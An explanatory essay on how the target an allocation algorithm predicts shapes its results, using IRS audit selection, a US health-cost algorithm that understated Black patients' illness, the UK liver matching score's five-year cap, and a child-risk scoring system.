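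Random audits avoid most of these problems. Under its National Research Program, the IRS draws a stratified random sample of returns, and examiners check each one almost line by line. The program produced about 72,000 audits for 2010 to 2014. Because the sample is random, researchers can take any selection rule, look up which of these returns it would pick, and add up what the examiners found on them. They can do this even for returns the IRS would never have chosen in its ordinary work, which the fund in the earlier example could not do for D and E. Sampling weights then scale the totals up to all taxpayers.

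### Revenue at a fixed audit rate

Black and colleagues trained several models on three quarters of the random audits and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked the test returns, and the top 0.644% were selected for audit. This was the average audit rate between 2010 and 2014, or about 1.125 million audits a year. The classifiers predicted the chance that a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200, while the regression model predicted the understatement in dollars. The oracle ranked returns by the true understatement.

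| Rule | What it ranks by | No-change rate | Revenue per year | Examiner cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest classifier | Chance of an error | 3.5% | $3.05bn | $0.08bn |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | Chance of an error | 4.2% | $4.05bn | $0.08bn |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | 12.8% | $6.07bn | $0.21bn |
| Random-forest regression | Predicted dollars | 23.3% | $10.22bn | $0.50bn |
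| Oracle | True dollars | 0% | $29.40bn | $0.33bn |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up patterns that a linear method misses. The random-forest classifier has by far the best no-change rate of the feasible rules, but it raises the least money. Its average audit brings in about $2,700, compared with $5,400 for the older linear method and $9,100 for the regression.

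The better classifier does worse because it is good at finding near-certain errors, which tend to be on the returns of people with low and middle incomes. High earners misreport more often and by larger amounts, but their errors are harder to predict. The random-forest classifier selected nobody from the top fifth of the income distribution, and its overlap with the oracle's choices rounds to zero, compared with 23% for the regression.

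The random-forest classifier forgoes $26.35 billion compared with the oracle, and that loss divides as follows:

objective gap = 10.22 − 3.05 = $7.17 billion

prediction gap = 29.40 − 10.22 = $19.18 billion

The objective gap is about 27% of the loss, compared with five sixths in the fund example. Changing the target more than triples revenue, but the IRS would still collect only about a third of what the oracle would. The gain over the linear classifier, which is closest to what the IRS has used, is smaller, at $4.15 billion, and combines the effects of a new target and a new method.

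These figures are rough, and they do not measure what the IRS actually lost, because Black and colleagues did not have the agency's models. The test set contains about 18,000 returns, and if each one stood for the same number of taxpayers, the budget would cover only about 116 of them. The sampling weights change that number, but the billions in the table probably still depend on a small number of audits, and the published results give no margins of error. A second regression method, gradient boosting, gave $10.20 billion. That is reassuring about the choice of method but not about the sample, because both methods used the same one.

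Two other features of the data probably make the objective gap look too small. Earlier research has found that random audits miss some of the evasion by the highest earners. Black and colleagues also capped misreported amounts at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The budget covers less than 1% of returns, so if the 99th percentile refers to the whole population, every return the oracle selects would have the same capped value, however large its actual error.

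Raising a classifier's threshold may fix it. When Black and colleagues trained the random forest to predict errors above $10,000 instead of $200, its revenue rose to $10.1 billion, about the same as the regression's. The no-change rate rose to 64.1%, probably because any audit that found less than $10,000 now counted as a failure. The higher threshold works for the same reason that a label for the top 1% of cases can match the oracle at a 1% budget. A threshold of $5,000 was a poor compromise, with revenue of $6.48 billion and audits shifted even further towards people with low incomes.

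Black and colleagues also tried to correct the tilt towards poorer taxpayers by imposing fairness constraints on the random-forest classifier. A constraint meant to equalise audit rates across income groups cut revenue to $2.75 billion, and one meant to catch the same share of misreporters in every group cut it to $0.69 billion. Requiring only that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced revenue only slightly, to $3.00 billion, but it mostly spread the same kind of audit more evenly. The regression's audit rate rose with income nearly as the oracle's did, without any constraint. Here, changing the target reduced both the unfairness and the lost revenue because they had a common cause.

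### Audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a refundable credit for workers with low or moderate incomes. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014, and the average credit was $2,122. Its rules on who may claim a child are complicated, and the US Treasury estimates that around a quarter of payments are improper. In recent years at least 40% of individual audits have been of EITC returns, and nearly all of these audits are done by post.

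*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the random audits to test a subtler change of target. Both of its models predicted dollars, but one predicted all of a claimant's underreported tax and the other predicted only the amount overclaimed through the EITC and two other refundable credits. The second target is close to the official purpose of the Dependent Database. Each model selected 1.45% of EITC claimants for audit, the actual audit rate for 2014.

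| Rule | Underreporting per audit | Audits that find an error | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | $5,952 | 89.1% | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting | $10,164 | 90.2% | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Oracle for credit overclaims | $9,595 | 100% | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Oracle for total underreporting | $22,578 | 100% | 0.74% | 1.63% |
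| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | | | 3.00% | 1.04% |

The two predictive rules find errors almost equally often, so a manager comparing their no-change rates would have no reason to prefer either one. But the audits for total underreporting find 71% more money, a difference of $4,212 per audit. Across the roughly 410,000 audits of EITC claimants that the IRS made for 2014, that comes to about $1.7 billion a year.

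Predicting overclaims more accurately would not close that difference. Even with perfect knowledge of every claimant's overclaim, audits would find $9,595 each, less than an imperfect model of total underreporting finds. This is because an overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit. The EITC itself paid at most $6,143 in 2014, and only families with three or more children could get that much. Unreported income has no such limit, and some people with substantial businesses hide so much of their income that they appear to qualify for the credit. Underreported business income appeared in 86% of the returns selected with perfect knowledge of total underreporting, while 80% of those selected with perfect knowledge of overclaims had a mistake about a dependant.

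The model of credit overclaims finds $16,626 less per audit than the oracle for total underreporting. The objective gap accounts for $4,212 of this loss, or about a quarter, as in the study of all taxpayers. The prediction gap accounts for the other $12,414.

The narrower target may be a goal in itself rather than a proxy. The federal government has designated these credits as high-priority programmes, and officials may care more about a dollar paid to an ineligible claimant than a dollar of unpaid income tax. The credit rule finds $5,144 in overclaims and $808 in other underreporting per audit, while the broader rule finds $2,174 and $7,990. For the credit rule to come out ahead, a dollar of overclaimed credit would have to matter about 2.4 times as much as a dollar of other unpaid tax. A government could hold that view, but it should say so openly so that others can question it. Elzayn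 and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims first.

### Who gets audited

The choice of target also changes the racial distribution of audits. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used one estimator that tends to understate the difference in audit rates and one that tends to overstate it, and checked their assumptions against self-reported race in North Carolina voter records. Overall, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. The rates in the table come from the estimator that tends to understate the difference.

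The disparity persists among EITC claimants who underreport by similar amounts, so higher underreporting does not explain it. Much of it comes from selecting returns for likely errors rather than for total underreporting. Examiners found mistakes about dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues partly attribute this gap to lower marriage rates combined with rules that stop people from claiming the child of an unmarried partner. Claimants with the most hidden business income were disproportionately not Black. If the IRS had ranked claimants by predicted total underreporting, the disparity would have reversed.

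Prediction errors add to the disparity. The actual gap in audit rates was 1.96 percentage points, while perfect prediction of credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 points. Elzayn and colleagues found that birth records for the children on Black taxpayers' returns were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes it harder to confirm a valid claim. As with arrest data used to measure crime, the error is systematic, so more data of the same kind would not remove it.

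Examining a business also takes longer than checking a child's address. Examiner time costs an average of $369.70 for an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 for any other EITC return. Under the broader target, business returns would rise from 3% to 93% of audits. By these averages, the cost per audit would rise from about $33 to about $345, so the IRS would spend an extra $312 per audit to find an extra $4,212.

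That is worthwhile if the IRS can hire more examiners. If it can't, the credit audits compare better, because they find about $178 for each dollar of examiner time, while the broader audits find about $29. Elzayn and colleagues accept that in the short term the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns. Whether predicting dollars is the right correction depends on whether the IRS is limited by the number of audits or by the money to carry them out.

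### When the budget is in dollars

Black and colleagues tested this by replacing the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million, their estimate of the average annual cost of examiners' time between 2010 and 2014. They estimated the cost of each audit from its examiner's hours and pay, averaged over returns of a similar type and income. They then compared a ranking that ignores cost, which they call naive, with a ranking by the ratio of the model's score to the cost of the audit.

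| Model | Revenue, cost left out of ranking | No-change rate | Revenue, ranked by score per dollar of cost | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | $2.3bn | 22% | $18.8bn | 33% |
| Random-forest classifier | $3.7bn | 4% | $19.0bn | 29% |
| Random-forest regression | $2.2bn | 30% | $21.1bn | 35% |
| Oracle | $12.0bn | 0% | $41.0bn | 0% |

If returns are ranked without regard to audit cost, the regression does worst. The returns it picked in the earlier test cost about $440 each to audit, compared with about $70 for the random-forest classifier's picks, so the budget runs out after far fewer audits. An agency that replaced its classifier with a model that predicts dollars and changed nothing else could lose revenue.

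When the ranking accounts for audit cost, the regression is again best, but all three models do well and differ little. Switching from the classifier to the regression recovers $2.1 billion of the $22 billion forgone, while adding cost to the regression's ranking gains $18.9 billion. On these figures, ignoring the cost of an audit loses far more money than ignoring the size of the error.

Ranking by payoff per unit of cost is sound here because each audit uses only a small part of the budget, but Black and colleagues regard the resulting allocation as unfair. They estimate that audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. The rule therefore assigned almost all audits to people with low incomes, whichever model supplied the scores, a pattern similar to that of actual audits in 2014.

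The estimate that the ratio rule would raise $21.1 billion is doubtful because it takes revenue from random audits, in which examiners check nearly every line, but costs from ordinary audits, many of which consist of a letter about one issue. A letter that asks where a child lives will not uncover unreported income, so the ratio overstates the return on audits, especially the cheapest ones.

The cost figures also count only examiners' time. If each audit cost another $50 in processing and support, the cost of a $23 audit would triple, but a $370 audit would cost only 14% more. The figures leave out taxpayers' time too. At $23 each, $125 million would pay for more than five million audits, nearly five times the usual number, and about a third of them would find nothing wrong.

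Part of the return on cheap audits comes from taxpayers who do not respond. Black and colleagues cite a study of EITC audits by post in which up to 75% ended with a finding of non-compliance because the taxpayer did not reply, the letter never arrived or the reply was insufficient. A rule that maximises return on cost will therefore favour auditing people who do not contest the decision, whether or not they owe the money.

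### Full costs and later tax payments

Boning, Hendren and colleagues used a fuller measure of cost and reached the opposite conclusion about whom to audit in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (working paper 2023, journal article 2025). They combined the IRS's internal accounts with logs of what auditors did, and counted management, support staff, benefits, rent and technology as well as examiners' time. An in-person audit cost $6,418 on average, and wages for time spent on enforcement made up only 19% of that.

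The average audit brought in a little over twice what it cost. Audits of people in the bottom half of the income distribution returned $0.96 per dollar spent, compared with $2.18 for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles and $6.29 for the top 0.1%. High-income audits cost more, but the additional revenue more than covered the difference.

Average returns can mislead an agency deciding whether to expand audits, because additional audits may bring in less than existing ones. Boning and colleagues studied a 40% fall in the audit rate for returns filed between 2010 and 2014. The average revenue of the remaining audits stayed about the same, whereas it would have risen if the IRS had cut its least productive audits. This suggests that the IRS was not choosing audits by their return per dollar, and the evidence comes from what the agency actually did rather than from simulations. They also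 estimated that 27% of costs are fixed. Allowing for this, another dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the bottom half of incomes returns about $1, compared with $2.99 for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

An audit can also change how much tax people pay in later years. Boning and colleagues compared taxpayers the IRS audited at random with a control group it had not audited. The audited group paid more tax for up to 14 years. At a 3% discount rate, the extra payments were worth $3,258 per audit, about 3.2 times what the audit itself collected.

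Adding these payments raises the return on another dollar spent on audits to around $5 for taxpayers below the median income and close to $13 for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The headline figure for top earners is more than $12. These returns make a strong case for more audits but do not change who should be audited first. Boning and colleagues found similar deterrence effects at all income levels, so they applied the same multiplier to everyone, which leaves the ratio between returns for rich and poor taxpayers roughly unchanged. They had too little data to estimate the effect precisely for the top 1%, where a different response could matter most.

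The multiplier also assumes that deterrence grows in proportion to the money an audit collects. The estimate comes from random audits, most of which collect far less than the IRS's targeted audits, and a taxpayer who has just paid a large bill may not increase later payments by 3.2 times that amount.

Boning and colleagues also considered the burden on taxpayers, which the examiner-cost figures leave out. Raising an extra dollar by auditing people between the 90th and 99th percentiles costs them $1.13, including the tax they pay and the hassle. For people between the 20th and 30th percentiles, it costs $1.40.

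These results do not directly contradict the ratio rule in the earlier simulation. Boning and colleagues measured the average payoff of IRS audits, and an algorithm that selects individual tax returns could still find some profitable ones to audit among people with low incomes. But such audits are the best use of money in general only if examiners' time is the only cost counted. None of the three studies tests a rule that ranks individual tax returns by the full cost of an audit and everything it eventually collects, which is the comparison the IRS would need.

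### What the IRS has changed

GAO made six recommendations in April 2024, and the IRS agreed with all of them. One was to calculate the no-change rate in three ways: as the IRS does now, without any default audits, and without those that ended because the taxpayer never replied. Another was to judge the IRS's selection system by other measures, such as the revenue it protects.

The other four recommendations concern oversight. GAO wanted guidance on how planners should use research on the fairness of audits, a systematic review of everything that goes into the selection algorithms, guidance on testing them for demographic bias, and a check on the reliability of the custody and birth records. Review was needed because some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The scoring model could also give a lower score to a return that broke all the same rules as another return and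 more.

The IRS had already begun replacing that model and deployed the new one in 2024. In the pilot, the IRS looked at revenue as well as the no-change rate, and the new model selected mostly different returns from the old one. The no-change rate fell, but the new model also picked a high share of returns whose audits ended in default, so part of the improvement may come from finding people who do not respond. The IRS has also said it plans fewer postal audits focused on certain refundable credits, including the EITC.

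Progress on the recommendations has been slow, or at least hard to confirm. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six as open, but it had last updated their status in January 2025. The IRS said then that it would present the three no-change rates at its annual review in June 2025, and that it had begun to consider revenue as well as the no-change rate when reviewing the Dependent Database's rules. GAO had not yet seen documents showing whether this was enough.

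## What happens when spending or a capped score stands in for patients' need?

Hospitals can't put a dollar figure on how much extra care helps a patient, as tax examiners can on the errors they find, so developers of medical allocation systems have to predict something else. An American system predicted the patient's future cost, and a British one predicts years of survival, counting no more than five.

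### Ranking patients by what they will cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Researchers outside a company rarely see how its software works, but they had the tool's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, and could check each patient's health afterwards.

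The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

Judged by cost, the tool treated Black and White patients similarly. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

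Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. From earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

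The two results are compatible because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reason, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are.

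### Where the 46.5% comes from

In the study's best-known result, correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues got the 46.5% figure by simulation, repeatedly swapping a White patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it until White and Black patients at the margin were equally ill.

The swaps use each patient's actual number of conditions in the year that the tool was trying to predict. No hospital has that information when it fills its places, so the 46.5% is closer to what perfect foresight would achieve than to what a working model would. Some later accounts miss this. For example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the 46.5%. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained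 a new model to predict a measure of illness instead of cost, the Black share was 26.7%.

### Three labels compared

They trained three models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models used the same method and predictors and differed only in their label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

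| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If the hospital wants to reach as much illness as possible, the cost label has an objective gap of 4.3 percentage points. With the same number of places, the model trained on illness reaches 41% more illness. The prediction gap is unclear because Obermeyer and colleagues do not report how much illness a perfect ranking would have reached.

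The developer's choice to predict total cost was reasonable on its face, because cutting costs is one of the programmes' aims and patients selected by illness account for 27% less spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden crises that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. If so, a hospital that wants to save money should probably predict avoidable costs, because this finds 15% more of them than predicting total cost does.

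The Black share of selected patients, in the last column, nearly doubles between the first and third rows, but it does not measure how much illness the programme reaches. Replacing a White patient who has four conditions with a Black patient who has four conditions would raise the Black share without changing the total illness reached. In these data, the two measures improved together because the patients that the cost label passed over were sicker.

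The number of conditions is also a proxy. It gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and it can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. It also doesn't measure how much the nurses' help would change a patient's health. Obermeyer and colleagues assume, as the health systems do, that the sickest patients would benefit most.

### What the doctors added

For most patients, doctors rather than the score made the final decision on enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the 1.3% of patients in the sample who joined the programme with groups of the same size picked by simulated rules.

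| How patients get a place | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| Worst predicted health | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Doctors enrolled slightly more Black patients than a random draw would have, but the patients they enrolled had no more illness. Ranking strictly by predicted health would have enrolled patients with more than twice as much illness as the actual programme did. Ranking by cost instead of health accounts for 2.9 points of that 4.3-point difference, and the other 1.4 points arise because enrolment did not closely follow even the cost ranking. The true loss may be smaller, because the simulations leave out many practical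 limits on who can join and doctors may have known which patients would make good use of the help.

### Relabelling with the developer

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

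The two teams then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the data, predictors and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, which is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. But the excess measures how equally the score treats two groups, and the published result doesn't include how much more illness the new score would reach in total. It also comes from a test on past records, not from a programme that selected patients with the new label. The company and the researchers planned to build a fuller version for a future release. The researchers also offered free help to other developers, according to *Research Insights* from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

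### How the UK matches livers to patients

The British system has a better target. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began matching livers to patients nationally. Before that, each region had its own list and put the most severely ill first. The new system aims to get more years of life from each donated liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

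The scheme mainly covers livers from donors who die when their brain stops working. Livers from donors whose heart has stopped still go to transplant centres, which choose the recipient. For the first kind, the process runs as follows:

1. Patients in the most urgent categories get the first offers.
2. If none of them takes the liver, a random draw sends it to one of two lists. Nine times in ten it goes to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and one time in ten to patients with less common conditions.
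3. For each patient on the main list, one statistical model predicts survival without a transplant.
4. Another model predicts survival with this particular liver. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient.
5. The difference between the two predictions is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if that patient's doctors decline, it passes to the next.

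A patient's score changes with every liver because the calculation includes the donor, as the charity British Liver Trust explains. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 4,910 livers reached the random draw between the scheme's launch and September 2025, excluding the first wave of Covid-19.

### Why a five-year limit works against the young

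The models count survival only up to five years. Let S₁(t) be the chance that a patient is alive after *t* years with the transplant, and S₀(t) the chance without it. Adding up the difference between them over time gives the average number of years gained:

full gain = ∫₀^∞ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, counted gain = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

The effect is easiest to see if everyone's survival is certain. Suppose four patients are waiting for one liver.

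| Patient | Years left without transplant | Years left with transplant | Full gain | Counted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, moderately ill | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |
| Aged 30, very ill | 1 | 40 | 39 | 4 |
| Aged 60, very ill | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Aged 65, close to death | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The 65-year-old gets the liver and gains 5.5 years, whereas the very ill 30-year-old would have gained 39. The 33.5 years of life lost are all objective gap, because the predictions in this example are perfect. The cap counts 40, 15 and 6 years of survival with a transplant as 5 years each, so only survival without a transplant affects the ranking.

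Narayanan, Wang and colleagues note in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant. Because the score counts survival only up to five years, the average counted survival is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score is then roughly 4.5 minus the expected years without a transplant, which makes it a measure of need. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because the main argument for replacing the old severity score was that the new one would take survival after the transplant into account.

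The developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones. *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation*, a US proposal from 2009, had already ranked patients by the difference in average lifetime over five years. A British patient group objected to the cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began, arguing that it would underestimate how much younger patients gain.

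### How much younger patients lose

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The cap alone can't explain this, since it would only put a young patient level with an equally ill older one. Age also matters, because the model predicts, correctly according to Narayanan and colleagues, that younger patients survive longer without a transplant. *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, raises concerns about both the cap and the weight the calculation gives to age.

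The website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients wait on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. This figure doesn't show whether the difference is unfair or whether the younger patients are less ill. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the scheme started, livers shifted from younger to older patients and death rates evened out across ages.

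That levelling could be called a success by people who care about equal chances of survival, or a loss by people who count years of life, because someone who dies at 30 loses more years than someone who dies at 65. The 2015 patient group made the argument about years of life. The scheme's aims include increasing years of life and reducing deaths on the waiting list, and a score that mostly measures need is much better suited to reducing those deaths.

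The loss in years is also uncertain, because real patients differ less than the ones in the table. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares US patients who had a transplant with patients who did not, over a period well beyond five years. The average gain was 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69 and 3.67 at 70 or over. The youngest adults gained less than the middle-aged because they lived much longer without a transplant. But these figures also count years only up to a limit, so they too understate the gain of someone who might live another forty years. The comparison is also not randomised, because doctors decide who gets a transplant. The results suggest that a longer horizon would favour patients in their thirties and forties over those in their seventies, but not necessarily the youngest adults over everyone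 else.

### Why patients with cancer rarely got an offer

The scheme disadvantaged patients with liver cancer for a different reason. Its model of waiting-list survival predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it, so cancer lowered a patient's score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the main ranking.

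The scheme uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data sources. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other respects. The effect was hard to see because no single number in either model was obviously wrong. It showed up only when researchers ran simulated patients through both.

This was a failure of prediction rather than of the target, so extending the horizon from five years to forty would not have fixed it. US data also contradict the British model. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (the most common liver cancer) reports that average survival without a transplant was always lower for patients with cancer. Except among the most severely ill, patients with cancer also gained more years than other patients with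 the same severity score. But most cancer patients who had a transplant gained between 0.12 and 1.96 years over five years, compared with 2.48 to 3.45 for most others, because they tended to have their transplant while their liver still worked fairly well. A correct model would therefore not put cancer patients first in general, but it would not penalise them for having cancer.

Defenders of the scheme replied to its critics in *The Lancet*. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the replies. Raj and colleagues argue that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They add that the scheme reduced deaths on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle argue that the severity score critics prefer has its own problems with cancer patients. Raj and colleagues give a medical reason for ranking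 some cancer patients lower, but it concerns survival after a transplant, and the error was in predicting survival without one.

### Whether the scheme saved lives, and what has changed

The case for the scheme began with a simulation in which ranking by benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life than the existing system, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen.

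The longer record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. Covid-19 disrupted part of this period, and the country moved from regional to national matching on the same day it adopted the score, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national matching explains some of the improvement. None of these figures measures how many years of life are lost because of the cap. Measuring that would require re-ranking past offers with a longer horizon and comparing the total years of life under each ranking.

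NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score's calculations without removing the cap. While updating the models, its statisticians got unexpected results, which they traced partly to the years of patient data used as the baseline. In spring 2021 the advisory group decided to use patients who joined the list between 2013 and 2016, according to an NHS Blood and Transplant paper. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 the organisation also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

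Another change gives national priority, regardless of score, to patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden collapse of an already damaged liver. Many of them are in their thirties or forties, and according to the Royal Free Hospital in London, 70% used to die within 28 days. The change helps few patients, since only 96 people with this condition joined the transplant list between 2018 and September 2025.

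A full review of the scheme followed. In March 2025, British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. In September, PSC Support and other patient groups asked the reviewers to consider years of life beyond the five-year cap, since more data are now available. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 lists two changes, neither to the score (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). The review committee has since finished its work. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe, a co-author of the study by Attia and colleagues, as one of two people leading the implementation. In late 2025, statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required.

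### Choosing a target because it is easy to predict

The US developer predicted cost partly because insurance claims record it well, and the British developer predicted only five years ahead because the data went no further. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a case where the developer seems to have chosen what to predict because it was easy to predict. Their working paper reviews audits of AI systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and counts fewer than twenty published audits in ten years. Most of its evidence comes from audits by their own organisation, Eticas.

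One of these, in 2019 and 2020, covered a national system in South America that scores 3.9 million children and gives local childhood offices a monthly list of those most at risk. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family, though officials describe the score as the child's risk of harm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the developers chose this target from five possible ones because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to harm.

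Many children who suffer serious harm never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. This is the selective labels problem again, and it leads the model to direct caseworkers towards children who resemble past cases. A child was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had been through the agency.

The system had an area under the curve of 0.94. If one child who entered the programme and one who did not are picked at random, the model gives the first a higher score 94% of the time. This figure looks excellent partly because only about 3 children in 1,000 enter the programme, and most of the others are easy to rank low. The alert threshold was the top 5% of scores, which included 73% of the children who were later separated.

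Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would enter the programme. The system would flag 5,000 children, including 219 of those 300. It would miss the other 81, and about 96% of its alerts would concern children who were not separated. These figures measure only how well the system predicts the proxy. The audit has no count of harmed children, so nobody can calculate how much harm the system overlooks or how many more children a better target would reach.

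The audit does measure how scores differ between groups. The system rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lack the identity number that links their records. Indigenous children got higher scores than others, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Scores were also higher for children whose parents had less education and for those in areas with lower incomes. Without a measure of harm, these differences are hard to interpret. Poverty may increase the risk of harm, or it may only increase the chance that an agency intervenes, and the model's target doesn't distinguish between the two.

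The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore do not name the country or the funder, so other researchers cannot check their figures. The pair do not know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children.

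## Should resources go to those at highest risk or those who gain most?

The hospitals that gave extra care to the sickest patients assumed that those patients would gain most from it, and many other programmes make the same assumption. Over half of US public schools use software that predicts which students will drop out, so that counsellors can reach them. A 1993 federal law requires states to predict who will still be unemployed when their regular benefits end, and to use the prediction in deciding who gets extra job training. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) describes both examples. An organisation can predict risk from past records alone, but to find out who gains from the help, it normally has to run a randomised experiment.

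### Four types of case

Suppose a college texts students to remind them to renew their financial aid by a deadline. Students fall into four types, depending on whether they would file without the reminder and whether they would file with it.

| Type of student | Files without a reminder | Files with a reminder | Effect of the reminder | Risk of not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files anyway | Yes | Yes | 0 | Low |
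| Needs the reminder | No | Yes | +1 | High |
| Won't file either way | No | No | 0 | High |
| Put off by the reminder | Yes | No | −1 | Low |

A risk model predicts only whether a student will file without a reminder. Even a perfect one would group students who would file only if reminded with those who won't file either way. Ranking by risk works well if most high-risk students would file if reminded, and badly if most wouldn't.

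An offer of help can put people off. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a large field experiment in which a company advised some customers to switch to a cheaper plan, hoping that they would stay longer. Within three months, 10% of the customers who got the advice had left, compared with 6% of those who did not, so the advice drove away at least 4 customers in every 100. One explanation in the paper is that the advice prompted customers who had stayed out of inertia to reconsider.

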